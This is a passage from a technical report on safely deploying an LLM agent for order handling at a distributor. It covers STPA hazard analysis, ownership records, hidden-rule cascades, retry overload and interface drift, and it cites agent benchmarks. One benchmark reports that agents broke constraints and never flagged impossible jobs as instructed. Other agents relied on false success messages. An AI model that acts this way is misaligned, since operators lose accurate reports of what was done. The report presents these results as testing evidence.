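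3. For each control action, find the circumstances in which it would lead to a hazard.
4. Work out why that might happen.

Leveson and Thomas report that in every comparison, STPA found all the causes that older methods found, plus many more, and took less time and money. They are promoting their own method, but MIT PSAS, the research partnership behind much of this work, lists a 2024 evaluation in which outside experts from aviation authorities and NASA identified both benefits and limitations. STPA has been used mainly in fields such as aviation, so applying it to an agent that handles orders extends it beyond those fields.

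At the distributor, "release order" is a good command to analyse because it sends goods out of the door. When the agent confirms a reservation on the stock screen, the order joins the picking list and warehouse staff load it onto the next van. The losses to prevent are lost goods or money and lost customers. Three hazards could lead to them:

- H1: parts leave the warehouse without a valid invoice
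- H2: an invoiced order misses its van
- H3: the parts on the van differ from the customer's order

"The agent misreads the screen" does not belong on this list of hazards because it is a possible cause, and listing causes this early makes it easy to overlook other causes. The handbook recommends listing no more than about seven to ten hazards.

Next, the distributor sets out who can command what, and what they find out afterwards.

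| Controller | Control actions | Feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Operations manager | set the agent's limits, pause it, restart it | daily reconciliation, customers' complaints |
| Clerk | approve or reject the agent's proposals, pause the agent | each proposal and the records behind it |
| Agent | reserve parts, release order, cancel a reservation | stock screen, invoice numbers in the billing database |
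| Warehouse staff | pick and load parts, hold an order, change a reservation | picking list, parts on the shelves |
| Finance staff | cancel an invoice, close an account | rejected lines, payments |

The table shows two problems. Rejected lines reach only finance, so an agent waiting for an invoice cannot tell that none is coming. And both the agent and the warehouse staff can change a reservation, but neither learns that the other has done so. The handbook warns that a map like this shows only which commands a controller can send, not whether anyone will obey them.

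The third step asks the same four questions about every command.

| How the command can be unsafe | "Release order" | Hazard |
|---|---|---|
| The controller does not give it | The agent does not release an order when the invoice is valid and the parts are in stock | H2 |
| The controller gives it | The agent releases an order when finance has cancelled the invoice | H1 |
| | The agent releases 400 sets when the customer ordered 40 | H3 |
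| The controller gives it too early, too late or out of order | The agent releases an order before the hourly import has created the invoice | H1 |
| | The agent releases an order after the day's last van has left | H2 |
| The command stops too soon or lasts too long | Does not apply, because a release is a single command | |

The last question matters more for reservations because they stay in place for some time. The agent might keep 40 sets reserved long after the customer has cancelled.

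Each entry names the controller, the type of error, the command, the circumstances and the hazard, as in "The agent releases an order when finance has cancelled the invoice [H1]". The circumstances must be the real ones, not the agent's beliefs about them. "The agent releases an order when it wrongly concludes that the invoice is valid" would mix in a cause, which belongs in the fourth step. An entry stays on the list even if a safeguard exists, such as a driver who checks the paperwork, because analysts using STPA assume that safeguards can fail.

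Reversing an entry gives a rule, or constraint, such as "the agent must not release an order when finance has cancelled the invoice." The fourth step is to ask how the agent could break that rule. It might find the invoice at 11:02, finance might cancel it at 11:05, and the agent might release the order at 11:06 without checking again. Finance may have assumed the agent would check for cancellations, while the agent's operators assumed finance would phone the warehouse. A correct command can also fail after the agent gives it, as happened with the garage's brake pads. Tests before go-live can look for technical causes such as a timed-out session, but someone still has to be responsible for checking that the release took effect.

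### Four thousand rules without an owner

Thomas, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *System Safety for Health Information Technology Report*, used STPA to study a case of unclear ownership at the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which provides health care to veterans. The VA's clinical decision support software, which shows alerts and reminders to doctors and nurses, follows about 4,000 fixed rules. It is therefore not an AI agent, but it has to keep up with medical guidelines, a vendor's software and many clinics' habits.

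Councils of clinicians request new rules, and a health IT team builds them. After that, no one is responsible for updating a rule when medical guidelines change, checking whether it helps, or looking for unintended effects. Many groups wrongly assume that the health IT team does this. Only three or four people manage the whole catalogue of rules, and they learn of a broken rule mainly when a clinician chooses to report it. If the fault began more than 30 days earlier, the detailed logs are no longer available.

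About a third of the rules come from the vendor, which does not reliably announce updates. The VA is several versions behind on some of those rules. Its IT team writes extra rules to fill gaps in the vendor's, and the next update can break these additions.

One rule copies a patient's latest measured weight into the field that clinicians use to calculate doses. Ward staff value the rule because they often forget to enter the weight. Cancer specialists need the weight to stay fixed throughout a course of chemotherapy, so they have to review the treatment plan by hand after a routine visit elsewhere changes the weight. The rule works as its designers intended, so the VA needs someone with the authority to decide between the two groups.

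Thomas and colleagues relied on interviews and did not measure how often patients were harmed. In a 2023 study of how US laboratories exchange data, some of the same researchers interviewed 50 people and again found unclear accountability for the exchanges, according to MIT PSAS. The second study does not independently confirm the first, because they share authors and a method for finding this kind of gap. Still, the VA findings are specific enough to act on. The main recommendation is to give the rules a formal owner, in a role that survives reorganisations and staff turnover. That owner would also record who asked for each rule, why, and what has changed since.

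Newer AI tools at the VA have raised a similar problem. According to FedAgent's *VA Watchdog Flags Patient Safety Risks from AI Use*, the inspector general found that the department's AI leadership authorised two chat tools for clinical use without coordinating with the National Center for Patient Safety.

### Legal duties of the deploying organisation

In the United States, an organisation may be liable for choosing an agent without reasonable checks (negligent selection) or failing to monitor or control it reasonably (negligent supervision), according to *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* (Gabison and Xian, 2025). If the organisation exercises enough control over the agent, courts might also hold it responsible for the agent's acts, much as they hold an employer responsible for an employee's. The agent's maker could be liable for a defective product, so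 the paper advises both sides to settle by contract who bears which losses. The paper interprets general principles, which vary between states, and applies them largely to hypothetical cases. Federal agencies have more specific guidance. An Office of Management and Budget memorandum requires them to identify high-impact uses of AI and apply minimum risk management practices, according to U.S. Medicine, although one VA AI leader said the current approach is to "push risk management down to the lowest reasonable level". The memorandum is addressed to agencies, not to private firms like the distributor. Duties differ by country and sector and can change quickly, so the distributor should have a lawyer confirm before go-live which ones apply wherever it operates.

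### The ownership record

Even where the law holds the whole company responsible, specific people have to supervise. The distributor can list them in an ownership record of about a page. The accidents and the VA study suggest that such a record would help, but no one has tested this with agents.

| What needs an owner | Owner | The owner's job |
|---|---|---|
| The result, from order to delivery and invoice | Operations manager | reads the daily reconciliation, settles conflicts between teams, answers to the customer |
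| Order interface | Sales systems lead | explains what each field means, fixes faults in the connection |
| Stock interface | Warehouse systems lead | does the same for the stock screen, tells the agent's operators when staff change reservations |
| Billing interface | Finance systems lead | does the same for the file and database, passes on rejected lines and cancelled invoices |
| The agent's instructions and model | Automation lead | tests every change, checks that commands took effect |
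| The agent's credentials | IT security lead | issues accounts in the agent's own name, reviews their permissions, withdraws them |
| Change notices | Integration coordinator | collects notices from the teams and vendors, confirms that someone has tested the agent against each change |
| Power to stop | Duty clerk, and any of the people above | pauses the agent without asking permission |

The broken signal at the steelworks is a good argument for naming one owner for each interface, even though there is a team on each side. The operations manager is a better owner for the result than the chief executive, who may be several levels removed from the people doing the work. The record should list posts, with the current holder and a deputy for each, so that it doesn't lapse when someone leaves. In a small firm, one person may hold most of the posts.

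The change notices need a sender and a recipient. The helicopters' exemption was official, but the fighter pilots never received notice of it. If the warehouse plans to count in boxes of ten from Monday, its systems lead should tell the coordinator the week before and wait for a reply before making the change. The coordinator can ask the duty clerk to pause releases if the test isn't finished by Monday. If a vendor refuses to send notices, the coordinator has to check for its updates.

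Several people should be able to stop the agent. Leveson and Thomas note that giving several operators a direct way to abort saves time in an emergency, but that shared control can leave each of them expecting another to act. The distributor can let any of these people stop the agent but make the duty clerk responsible for watching it. Only the operations manager should restart the agent, after finding out why someone stopped it. An approval gate doesn't replace the power to stop the agent, because a clerk who approves one release at a time may not notice that 50 others are wrong.

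The operations manager needs more than a title to have authority over the three teams. Each team lead should agree to the record in writing, and the manager needs some budget for tests that involve all three systems. If finance will not agree to pass on cancelled invoices, the agent should not release orders by itself.

To check the record, the distributor can list each constraint from the STPA map with who enforces it and who would notice if it failed. For cancelled invoices, the finance systems lead makes the cancellations visible, the automation lead has the agent check for them again just before it releases an order, and the operations manager looks for mistakes in the daily reconciliation. For invoiced orders that miss their van, the automation lead has the agent reread the stock screen after each release. If that check had failed on Tuesday, the operations manager would have seen an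 invoice with an unconfirmed reservation that evening, and the garage could have had its brake pads on Wednesday.

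## Finding side effects and feedback loops before go-live

The people in the distributor's ownership record can only watch for problems they know about. An agent can make a correct entry that triggers rules its operators have never heard of, or repeat a sensible request until an old system can't keep up. Both problems emerge from the interaction between the agent and the three systems, so testing each one separately would miss them. Researchers have tested agents on hidden rules, but most of what is known about overload comes from conventional software. It applies to agents by analogy, since they also wait for replies and retry.

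### Valid entries that set off hidden rules

Suppose the distributor's stock system marks a part as scarce when fewer than 50 sets are free, and then cuts every unconfirmed reservation of that part to 20 sets. With 100 sets free, the agent reserves 40 for the garage and then 20 for another customer. That leaves 40 free, so the system marks the part as scarce and cuts the garage's reservation to 20. The stock screen accepted both entries, and the garage still receives an invoice for 40.

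*World of Workflows* (Gupta, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on such cascades. The test runs on a developer copy of ServiceNow, a platform that companies use to manage equipment, staff requests and IT faults. The copy contains more than 4,000 business rules, which react at once when a record changes, and 55 workflows, which carry out longer processes. The agents cannot see either. In one example, a single update caused 88 changes in four tables.

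In the main example, one workflow runs whenever someone assigns an equipment asset to a user. If the user now has more than three assets, it lowers their security clearance by one level. A second workflow runs whenever a clearance level changes, and takes away any asset that needs a higher level than the user now has. An agent has to assign assets D and E to a user whose clearance is just high enough for both. Assigning D is allowed, but it takes the user past three assets, so the first workflow lowers their clearance. The user may now lose assets and is no longer cleared for E, but the agent sees only that its commands succeeded.

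The benchmark has 234 tasks. In 67 of them, a model predicts the changes that an action will cause, and in another 67 it works backwards from the changes to the action. In 50, it finds which action in a recorded sequence broke which constraint, such as a ban on publishing flagged articles. In the last 50, an agent has to complete a job of about 13 steps without breaking a constraint. Agents did these jobs once with only the ordinary replies from their tools and once with audit records as well, which list every changed field with its old and new value.

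| Model | Ordinary replies: completed | Ordinary replies: completed within constraints | With audit records: completed | With audit records: completed within constraints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 22% | 2% | 32% | 14% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 38% | 6% | 42% | 16% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 32% | 4% | 58% | 30% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 26% | 8% | 36% | 14% |

Sonnet 4.5 completed 16 of the 50 jobs with ordinary replies and 29 with audit records, but it broke a constraint in 14 jobs either way. The audit records also doubled the cost, from $1.79 to $3.60 a job. Some jobs were impossible within the constraints, and none of the models managed to report these cases as instructed.

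These models date from late 2025. The benchmark covers one platform, and its 50 jobs are five variants of each of only ten templates. Many companies could not supply the audit records, because these can be restricted, or slow or expensive to obtain. The distributor's agent has no such records for the stock system and can see only the screen.

Gao, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Safe, Persistent, and Evolving Agent Harness for Understanding Partially Observable Worlds*, tested four 2026 models on 20 of the same jobs. Unaided, the models completed 20% to 35% of them within the constraints. The researchers then added a program that checked every proposed action against the constraints before allowing it. This prevented many violations, but only two of the four models completed more jobs properly; an agent can't respect a limit on clearance if it doesn't know that the clearance has changed.

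The bigger gain came from a list of hidden rules, which the system inferred from practice jobs and confirmed by experiment. With both the list and the checking program, the models completed 65% to 80% of jobs within the constraints. Removing the list cut one model's score from 75% to 40%, while removing the checking program cut it only to 70%. There were 20 jobs, each worth five percentage points, so small differences mean little. The test jobs were also new variants of the practice jobs, so the result is weaker evidence of general ability. It is still encouraging for the distributor, whose agent would do the same few jobs all day.

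### Requests that pile up

The scarce-part rule can also produce a loop. If the agent detects that the garage's reservation has dropped to 20 and sets it back to 40, free stock falls to 40, which triggers the rule to cut the reservation again.

*Fail through the Cracks* (Tang, Bhandari and colleagues, 2023) collects 120 failures between systems, including a real feedback loop involving two programs that often run together in data centres. YARN shares out computing capacity in units called containers, and Flink, which processes streams of data, requests containers from YARN.

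1. Flink keeps a count of the containers it still needs and requests that number.
2. It lowers the count only when YARN reports that it has allocated some.
3. Every 500 milliseconds, Flink sends another request based on the count.
4. A large request takes YARN longer than that. In the example, 200 containers take 1,300 milliseconds. The count has not gone down by the next round, so Flink requests the outstanding containers again, plus more.
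5. The extra requests slow YARN further, and more rounds pass without an answer. The total went past 4,000.

If the requests are for one container, then two, then three, the total after *n* rounds is *n*(*n* + 1)/2. It passes 4,000 after 89 rounds, or about 45 seconds.

Each program meets its own specification, but Flink's code relies on getting an answer within half a second, which YARN's design doesn't guarantee. Tang and colleagues point out that testers won't find this kind of failure by simulating an outage, because both systems have to be running for it to occur. For the distributor, a useful test would delay the stock screen's reply to eight seconds when the agent waits only five. If the agent then enters "reserve another 40" again, it has started the same kind of loop.

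Unlike an ordinary overload, a metastable failure continues after its cause has gone. *Metastable Failures in the Wild* (Huang, Magnusson and colleagues, 2022) explains this with three states. A stable system has enough spare capacity to recover from a temporary overload. A vulnerable system copes with its normal load but might not recover from an extra burst. It enters the third state, metastable failure, if a trigger overloads it and a sustaining effect, such as retries, keeps it overloaded after the trigger has gone.

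Operators often choose the vulnerable state because it is cheaper. The article gives the example of a database that can answer 300 requests a second. Adding a cache (a store of recent answers) that handles 90% of requests lets the system serve 3,000 a second. If the cache fails at that load, the database gets ten times as many requests as it can answer.

Huang and colleagues found 21 metastable failures in public incident reports, with outages of 1.5 to 73.5 hours. Retries sustained more than half of them. They also describe a load test at Twitter that pushed a mature service into a metastable failure. Operators cut the load to more than 20% below its pre-peak level, but the success rate kept falling. The service recovered only after a restart.

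The distributor could cause a failure like this even at modest volumes. Suppose the stock screen can take 600 entries an hour and the agent normally makes 500, a reservation and a confirmation for each of 250 orders. Unconfirmed reservations lapse after two hours. A long billing outage leaves a backlog of confirmations. If more than 1,200 entries are waiting, a new confirmation spends over two hours in the queue, and its reservation lapses first. The agent has to reserve again, so each order now takes at least three entries, or 750 an hour in total. That is more than the screen can take, so the queue keeps growing even after billing recovers, until someone removes orders from it.

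### How retries multiply

Suppose the stock screen stops responding, and the agent, the adapter and the terminal software underneath are each set to try four times. Every attempt at one layer triggers four at the layer below, so one order produces 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 calls. At 250 orders an hour, the screen would receive 16,000 calls an hour, when it can handle only 600.

Retries are still worth keeping. In *AgentCheck*, Mazumder and Lia (2026) gave agents tools that timed out or returned errors. Adding retries raised the weakest agent's pass rate on some of these faults from 30% to 100%. But only one layer needs to retry. If the adapter retries and the other two layers don't, the worst case is four calls.

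The agent's own retries are the hardest to switch off. A programmer can set the adapter's number of attempts, but a model that gets an error may try again or try another route to the same result. The adapter therefore needs a limit on calls per order, perhaps with a circuit breaker, which cuts off all calls for a while after repeated failures.

### Amazon's outage of October 2025

Automated processes can also interfere with each other even when none of them starts out overloaded. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* describes how this happened to DynamoDB, a database service that many other AWS services depend on. No AI agent was involved, and the account is the company's own.

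Programs find DynamoDB through DNS, the internet's address book. One AWS program, the Planner, regularly writes a new plan for which addresses to list, and three copies of a second program, the Enactor, put the plans into effect. Late on 19 October, one Enactor was running unusually slowly. It had checked at the start that its plan was newer than the one in use, but by the time it reached DynamoDB's main address, a second Enactor had applied a much newer plan and started a clean-up to delete old ones. The slow Enactor overwrote the new plan with its old one, which the clean-up then deleted. DynamoDB's main address in the region no longer pointed to any servers, and no Enactor could repair it.

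Engineers restored the DNS records after 2 hours and 37 minutes, but the disruption lasted about 14 and a half hours because two other loops had started. Amazon's server rental service, EC2, has a management program that must renew a lease on each physical server every few minutes, and it needs DynamoDB to do this. Many leases expired. When DynamoDB came back, the program had so many leases to renew that the attempts timed out before they finished, and it put them back in the queue. AWS had no established procedure for this. Engineers eventually limited the incoming work and restarted parts of the program, which cleared the queue.

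Then health checks began testing new servers before their network settings had arrived. Working equipment failed the check and went out of service, then passed the next check and came back. This switching overloaded the health-check system, which triggered an automatic safeguard that removed more capacity. Engineers stopped this by turning off the safeguard.

The slow Enactor relied on an out-of-date check, as the distributor's agent would if finance cancelled an invoice just before the release. A second check shortens the gap but doesn't close it, unless the stock system can check and release in one step. Clean-up jobs need attention too. A nightly job that deletes reservations without a matching order has probably caused no trouble for years, because clerks don't reserve parts at night.

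Two of the fixes that AWS announced would also suit the distributor. One limits how much capacity a load balancer can remove when health checks fail. The distributor could similarly cap how many reservations the agent can cancel in an hour. The other fix slows incoming work as the queue gets longer, and the distributor's equivalent would be a rule that the agent takes on fewer new orders when many are waiting.

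### Testing without a copy of the old system

The safest place to look for side effects and feedback loops is a full copy of the three systems. In the agent experiments, researchers could clear the data or start over after each trial. A legacy system may have no such copy, so the distributor has to begin with tests that change nothing and work up to live orders.

The STPA analysis showed which commands can cause harm. As a first step in finding side effects, the three teams now need to list every rule, timer, nightly job and automatic email that reacts to each of the agent's entries.

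| Agent's entry | What it sets off | Where that can lead |
|---|---|---|
| Reserve parts | two-hour timer, scarce-part rule | the reservation lapses or shrinks, and the agent reserves again |
| Add a billing line | an invoice, and a closed account if the customer passes the credit limit | billing rejects the customer's other lines, whose parts stay reserved |
| Confirm a reservation | picking list, email to the customer | the customer expects a delivery that finance may still cancel |

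A row whose last column leads back to its first is a possible loop, as with reservations here.

Tests with agents support making such a list. In *Do Enterprise Systems Need Learned World Models?*, Sethumadhavan Nair, Bechard and colleagues (2026) had models predict the changes that an action would cause, and scored the overlap between predicted and real changes from 0 to 100. Four leading models scored about 10 without the business rules and 38 to 42 with them. When the models had to look the rules up in the running system, they scored 30 to 32. The list therefore improves a model's predictions a great deal, but those predictions cannot replace a test. The hardest cases depended on the order in which the platform ran conflicting rules, and the written rules did not fully show that order. In an old stock system, the rules may be in code that nobody can read any more, and the list will contain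 only what the staff remember.

In the next test, the agent works through a few hundred past orders using recorded replies, and the distributor compares its entries with what the clerks did. The sample should include awkward orders, such as cancellations, shortages and month-end invoices. Mazumder and Lia's tool, AgentCheck, similarly records the replies of an agent's tools and replays them in later runs. If the agent makes a call that isn't in the recording, AgentCheck sends it to the live system, so the distributor's adapter would have to block any such call that writes data.

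Recordings also contain only what the old replies showed, so a replay can't reveal a side effect that the clerk couldn't see. Audit logs may fill some of the gaps. However, *Continual Enterprise World Model Discovery in Dynamic Systems* (Mishra, Vazquez and colleagues, 2026) reports that ServiceNow's log shows which field changed but not which rule changed it, and that it has no entry for a newly created record.

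After that, the agent can run in shadow, as in the read-only stage, with the adapter storing its entries instead of sending them. This shows how it handles today's orders rather than last year's. However, the screen won't show the agent's earlier entries. If the agent "reserves" 40 sets and looks at the screen again, the reservation isn't there. The adapter has to invent a reply, which reflects only the rules the testers already know about. A shadow run also adds no entries to the stock screen, so it cannot reveal overload. This assessment of what shadow runs show and miss is based on reasoning from the mechanisms above, not on agent tests.

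Testing with marked records is the first step that can reveal an unknown rule. The distributor creates a fictitious customer and a fictitious part in the live systems, with the agreement of all three teams. Someone notes every related record, makes one entry, and checks the records again immediately, after two hours and the next morning. They should try values on both sides of any suspected limit. In experiments by Gao and colleagues, a model first guessed that the system raised an asset's cost if it exceeded $10,000. Trials below that figure disproved the guess by showing that the system altered the cost when it created the asset but left a later correction in place. Of 64 such investigations, 50 confirmed the first guess, 8 led to a revised one and 6 were inconclusive. The investigations took 13 to 19 actions on average, and each started in a fresh environment.

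A live stock system can't be reset after a test. Test reservations stay in its history, and a fictitious shortage might trigger an order for real parts from a supplier. Rules that depend on a real customer's credit or past purchases may never run for a fictitious one. Testing will also miss some rules because nobody thought to try them. That was the main reason the three models tested by Mishra and colleagues found only 14 to 17 of the 20 rules they could have found, even though they could also read the rule definitions, which a legacy system might not allow.

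The same study shows why a person or a fixed program should keep the list up to date. When the researchers changed one rule and later added another, all three models detected both changes. But all three models kept a rule on their lists after the researchers removed it, even though the models had tried the action and seen that the effect no longer occurred.

Fault injection means creating errors on purpose to see how the agent responds. The adapter can delay, drop or falsify replies without touching the stock system. The most important fault to try is a success message for an entry that did not go through, which is what kept the garage's brake pads in the warehouse. *SSCBench* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) blocked changes to airline bookings while the tool reported success. In 101 of 141 runs, the agent went on as if the change had been made. Results varied widely between models, so a change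 of model is a reason to repeat the test. GPT-5.6 Luna read the booking again before relying on the message in all 29 of its runs, while DeepSeek V4 Pro did so in none of its 30.

Wrong data is also worth injecting. In tests by Mazumder and Lia, five agent set-ups handled most timeouts and error messages well but passed only about half of the cases with outdated, contradictory, irrelevant or missing data. Some of the models were small or old, and current ones would probably do better. Retries did not help with outdated data because a second request returns the same wrong data.

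The testers should run each fault more than once, because He and colleagues found that the same agent facing the same fault sometimes checked the true record before relying on the false message, sometimes only afterwards, and sometimes not at all. They should note which of these happened, as well as whether the job succeeded. AgentCheck injected only one fault at a time, so its results are little help in predicting cascades. The distributor should try a few combinations, such as a slow stock screen during a late billing import, and count the calls for each order. The adapter cannot imitate how the old system behaves under strain, but the Twitter case is a warning against load-testing the live system to find out.

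Finally, the agent can take a small share of live work, say 5%, or 100 orders a day, with a clerk checking each one. This is the only test in which real rules act on real orders. To be reasonably sure of meeting a hidden rule that affects one order in 1,000, the distributor again needs about 3,000 orders, which takes 30 working days. The test period should also include the end of a month, when finance runs jobs it doesn't run at other times.

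Giving the agent a small share of orders is a poor test for overload. Huang and colleagues showed in a controlled experiment that a smaller disturbance can push a system into a metastable failure when the system is more heavily loaded. With the agent handling 5% of orders, clerks still enter the rest, and they slow down when the screen does. The distributor should therefore raise the agent's share in steps and count stock entries per order at each one. If the count, normally two, rises to 2.6 when the agent goes from a quarter of the orders to half, the agent is probably reserving some parts more than once. At full volume, that would be 650 entries an hour, more than the screen can handle.

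## Detecting mismatched and changing interfaces

Tests before go-live show how the three systems behave at that time. The warehouse, sales and finance teams will keep changing them afterwards, and some initial mismatches will appear only when an unusual order arrives. Most of the evidence on how these problems arise comes from conventional software. Researchers have begun to test agents on interface drift, but mainly on changes to wording and format, which are the easiest to detect.

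### Form, meaning, timing and working practice

Many systems check the format of each message, but that catches only some changes.

| What changes | Example at the distributor | Does a format check catch it? |
|---|---|---|
| Form | the stock screen's "quantity" field becomes "packs" | yes |
| Meaning | the field keeps its name but counts cartons instead of single items | no |
| Timing | billing imports its file every three hours instead of every hour | no |
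| Working practice | sales staff enter a price of £0 for orders they will price later | no, because £0 is a valid number |

Because the import is slower, many reservations will lapse before their invoices exist, although the billing file looks the same. A change in working practice may involve no software, so it won't appear in any release note. The agent reads a price of £0, multiplies it by 40 and bills the garage nothing.

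Tang and colleagues describe a much larger problem at Google, where a deregistered monitor reported zero resource usage for the company's user-ID service. A quota system treated that zero as the expected load and cut the service's capacity, causing an outage that spread to YouTube and Gmail.

The agent's side of the interface can change as well. *Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026) lists model upgrades as a source of drift, because a new model may format its output differently in response to the same instructions. According to *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026), an agent's notes on how to use an interface become invalid when the interface changes, yet few systems track which version a note applies to. For example, a note that `so_required` works the opposite way from its name would mislead the agent if the vendor corrected the field.

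*REGAL* (Agrawal, 2026) uses the term "tool drift" for a growing gap between the tool description the model reads and what the tool computes. If the description specifies single items but the adapter returns cartons, the agent can reason correctly and still get the wrong answer. Agrawal's remedy is to generate both the description and the working code from one versioned file. The paper describes a prototype but doesn't test how much drift this prevents.

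### Failures between systems that work as specified

The best evidence on mismatches in general comes from the same collection of failures as the Flink and YARN loop. Tang and colleagues first read 55 public incident reports from Google, Microsoft Azure and AWS. Interactions between systems caused 11 of the incidents (20%). These 11 lasted from 10 minutes to 19 hours, with a median of 106 minutes, and eight also disrupted other services.

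Public incident reports contain few technical details, so the researchers studied seven open-source data systems that companies often run together. They identified 120 failures between systems from 360 randomly chosen bug reports. In every case, each system was behaving correctly by its own specification.

| Where the failure occurred | What it involved | Failures | Rough equivalent at the distributor |
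|---|---|---|---|
| Data plane | reading and writing data | 61 (51%) | quantities, prices, part numbers |
| Management plane | settings and monitoring | 39 (32%) | time limits, import schedules, logs |
| Control plane | scheduling, allocation and coordination | 20 (17%) | the order of reservation, invoice and release |

Of the 61 data failures, 42 concerned basics such as names and the structure or type of a value. For example, the storage system HDFS reported a compressed file's size as −1, but the data-processing program Spark required sizes to be zero or more, so its jobs failed. Tables were involved in 35 of the data failures, and simple name-value pairs in none. This is a good reason to keep the distributor's billing file to a few columns.

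Thirty failures on the management plane concerned settings. In 18 of these, a system ignored or overrode a setting that the people running it expected to apply.

Only three of the data failures produced wrong results, and 89 of all 120 failures involved a crash or something like it. But Tang and colleagues warn that people are more likely to notice and report a crash. The true share of silent failures could therefore be much higher.

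Ordinary testing does little to prevent these failures. Only 6% of Spark's integration tests, which check that parts of a program work together, covered the other systems that Spark depends on. Each of those tests used a single version of the other system, which might not be the version a company runs.

In a simple test of their own, the researchers then wrote 422 valid and invalid values through one interface of Spark or of the database system Hive and read them back through another. The test exposed 15 discrepancies in the versions current at the time, and developers acknowledged nine of them. In one, a decimal number with too many digits caused an error through one interface and became an empty value through another.

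The developers of the calling system made the fix in all but one of the fixed cases. The distributor's agent is also a caller, so its operators should expect to do most of the adjusting. Of the 115 fixes, 46 only added a check or improved error handling and left the interaction unchanged.

Upgrades are a common cause of mismatches. *Understanding and Detecting Software Upgrade Failures in Distributed Systems* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2021) covers 123 upgrade failures in eight systems. About two thirds came from incompatible versions. In about two thirds of those cases, one version could not read the other's data, and in the rest it could read the data but handled it wrongly. Developers caught 37% of the failures before release, although running two consecutive versions would have exposed more than 80%.

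*UpFuzz* (Han, P C and colleagues, 2026) found 15 new bugs of this kind in current storage systems. It also attributes two large outages to format inconsistencies between versions: CrowdStrike's in 2024, which crashed 8.5 million computers, and Google Cloud's in June 2025.

### Tests of agents whose tools change

Chattopadhyay, Halder and Roy (2026), in *Robust Function Calling for LLM Agents Under Interface Drift*, measured how well models call tools after superficial changes. They made three kinds:

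- outdated examples in a tool's description, with old field names
- new names for fields
- extra tools whose descriptions overlap with that of the right tool

Their repair method starts with an ordinary program that checks each call for a valid tool name, the required fields and the right structure. If a call fails this check, the model gets a list of the errors and one chance to correct the call. If the call names no tool, the model first has to choose one of the available tools.

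The main tests used Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model. The table gives the share of tasks it got right.

| Tasks | After the changes | After a plain retry | After repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 single requests (BFCL) | 0.580 | 0.610 | 0.805 |
| 300 dialogues (DICE) | 0.717 | 0.727 | 0.813 |

The retry figures come from separate runs, but the gap is too wide for a second attempt alone to explain the improvement. Some of the gain was unrelated to drift. Of the 45 additional BFCL tasks that the model got right after repair, it had failed 12 even before the changes.

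On the dialogues, adding a tool reduced accuracy the most, by 4.7 percentage points, compared with 1.3 for outdated examples and 0.7 for new field names. The distributor should therefore retest its agent whenever someone adds a tool, such as one for returns, even if the existing tools stay the same.

Results for other models varied. GPT-4o-mini, already an old model by 2026, had its BFCL score fall only from 0.865 to 0.840, and repair raised it to 0.860. Repair helped Llama-4-Scout much less, raising its score from 0.635 to 0.665, because the model often failed to name a tool at all.

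The checking program also flagged all 45 BFCL tasks and 20 of the 22 DICE tasks that Qwen3.5-9B had solved before the changes but failed afterward. These high detection rates are largely a result of the experiment's design. The researchers changed names, examples and tool lists but never what a tool did, so most wrong calls lacked something the format required. The results therefore don't show how often such a program would catch a change of meaning. If "quantity" had changed from single items to cartons, for example, the call would have been complete and well formed, and the program would not have flagged it.

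The surface changes in the experiment are realistic. Of the 11 entries the researchers examined in Notion's and Stripe's change logs, nine resembled them. The sample is tiny, but it suggests that a format check would be useful for many routine updates.

*Schema First Tool APIs for LLM Agents* (Sigdel and Baral, 2026) found that strict format rules reduced malformed calls but not well-formed calls that were wrong for the task. This evidence is weak because it comes from one tiny model that completed none of its tasks.

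The same request to a real tool can have different effects in different versions. In *When Valid Tool Calls Change Meaning*, Kim and Kang (2026) tested official releases of several tool servers. When a request to create a code repository omits the "private" setting, version 1.4.0 of GitHub's MCP server makes the repository private, while version 1.3.0 makes it public. If an agent prepares the request under 1.4.0 and an administrator returns to 1.3.0 before it runs, the repository will be public. Setting "private" explicitly avoided the problem.

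Comparing the descriptions of the two GitHub versions would have revealed the new default. The same check would have missed a change in DBHub, a database tool, because the relevant description was identical in versions 0.22.2 and 0.22.6. The earlier version altered data even in read-only mode, while the later one rejected the same call. Approval gates add to the risk, because a call that waits overnight for a clerk's approval may run on a different version from the one the agent planned for.

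A mismatch can also arise when an interface's machine-readable description omits the accepted values for a field. Ye and Dang (2026) report in *SilentProbe* that vendors often give these values only in the written documentation. One service returned 28,417 results for a search that included the seniority level "vp". When a model uses a reasonable term that the vendor doesn't use, the search returns no results but the same success code.

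### Repairs that pass the checks and are still wrong

Once someone notices a change, a model can draft a repair to the adapter. In *Accepted but Wrong*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) studied how often a wrong repair passes the pre-release checks. They built 73 tasks, most of them based on 60 documented changes in the programming platforms Python and Node.js and the database SQLite. Each task had a short program that worked on the old version. In one task, a newer version of Python adds decimal numbers more accurately, so its totals no longer match those already stored in a ledger.

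In the main experiment, each repair was chosen from documented pieces of code, so the researchers could run every possible repair and count how many wrong ones each check would let through.

| Inputs used in the check | Wrong repairs released | Correct repairs blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Typical inputs | 41.0% | 1.0% |
| Typical inputs and one written from the release note | 6.5% | 1.0% |
| Typical inputs and up to three from a model that had read the release note but not the program | 7.0% | 1.0% |

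The single extra input made such a difference because typical inputs often don't use the part that changed. In an earlier, smaller study by the same group, 80% of wrong repairs passed a check that the program ran and returned the right type of output.

The distributor could easily make this mistake. Suppose an upgrade of the stock system adds a comma to quantities of 1,000 or more. A repaired adapter might pass a test on 50 old orders because none reaches 1,000, and then read a stock of "1,200" bolts as 1. Someone who had read the release note would include a part with more than 1,000 in stock in the test.

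When models wrote whole programs instead of choosing pieces of code, the extra input cut the share of wrong programs that were released from 52% to 11% for the open model gpt-oss-20b. GPT-5.6-luna made fewer mistakes, with 23 wrong programs among the 199 that ran, but they were harder to catch, and the share released fell only from 71% to 48%. About 17% of wrong repairs chosen to match the old output on typical inputs still passed with the extra input.

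Chen and colleagues got the correct answers for their tests by running the old program on the old version. When they used answers from gpt-oss-20b instead, the tests rejected 61 of 94 correct programs. The distributor should therefore record the stock system's replies to its test cases before an upgrade, because the old version may be gone afterwards. All of the tasks in the study came with a published note of what had changed, but a warehouse that reorganises its shelves may never write one.

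### A routine for catching changes

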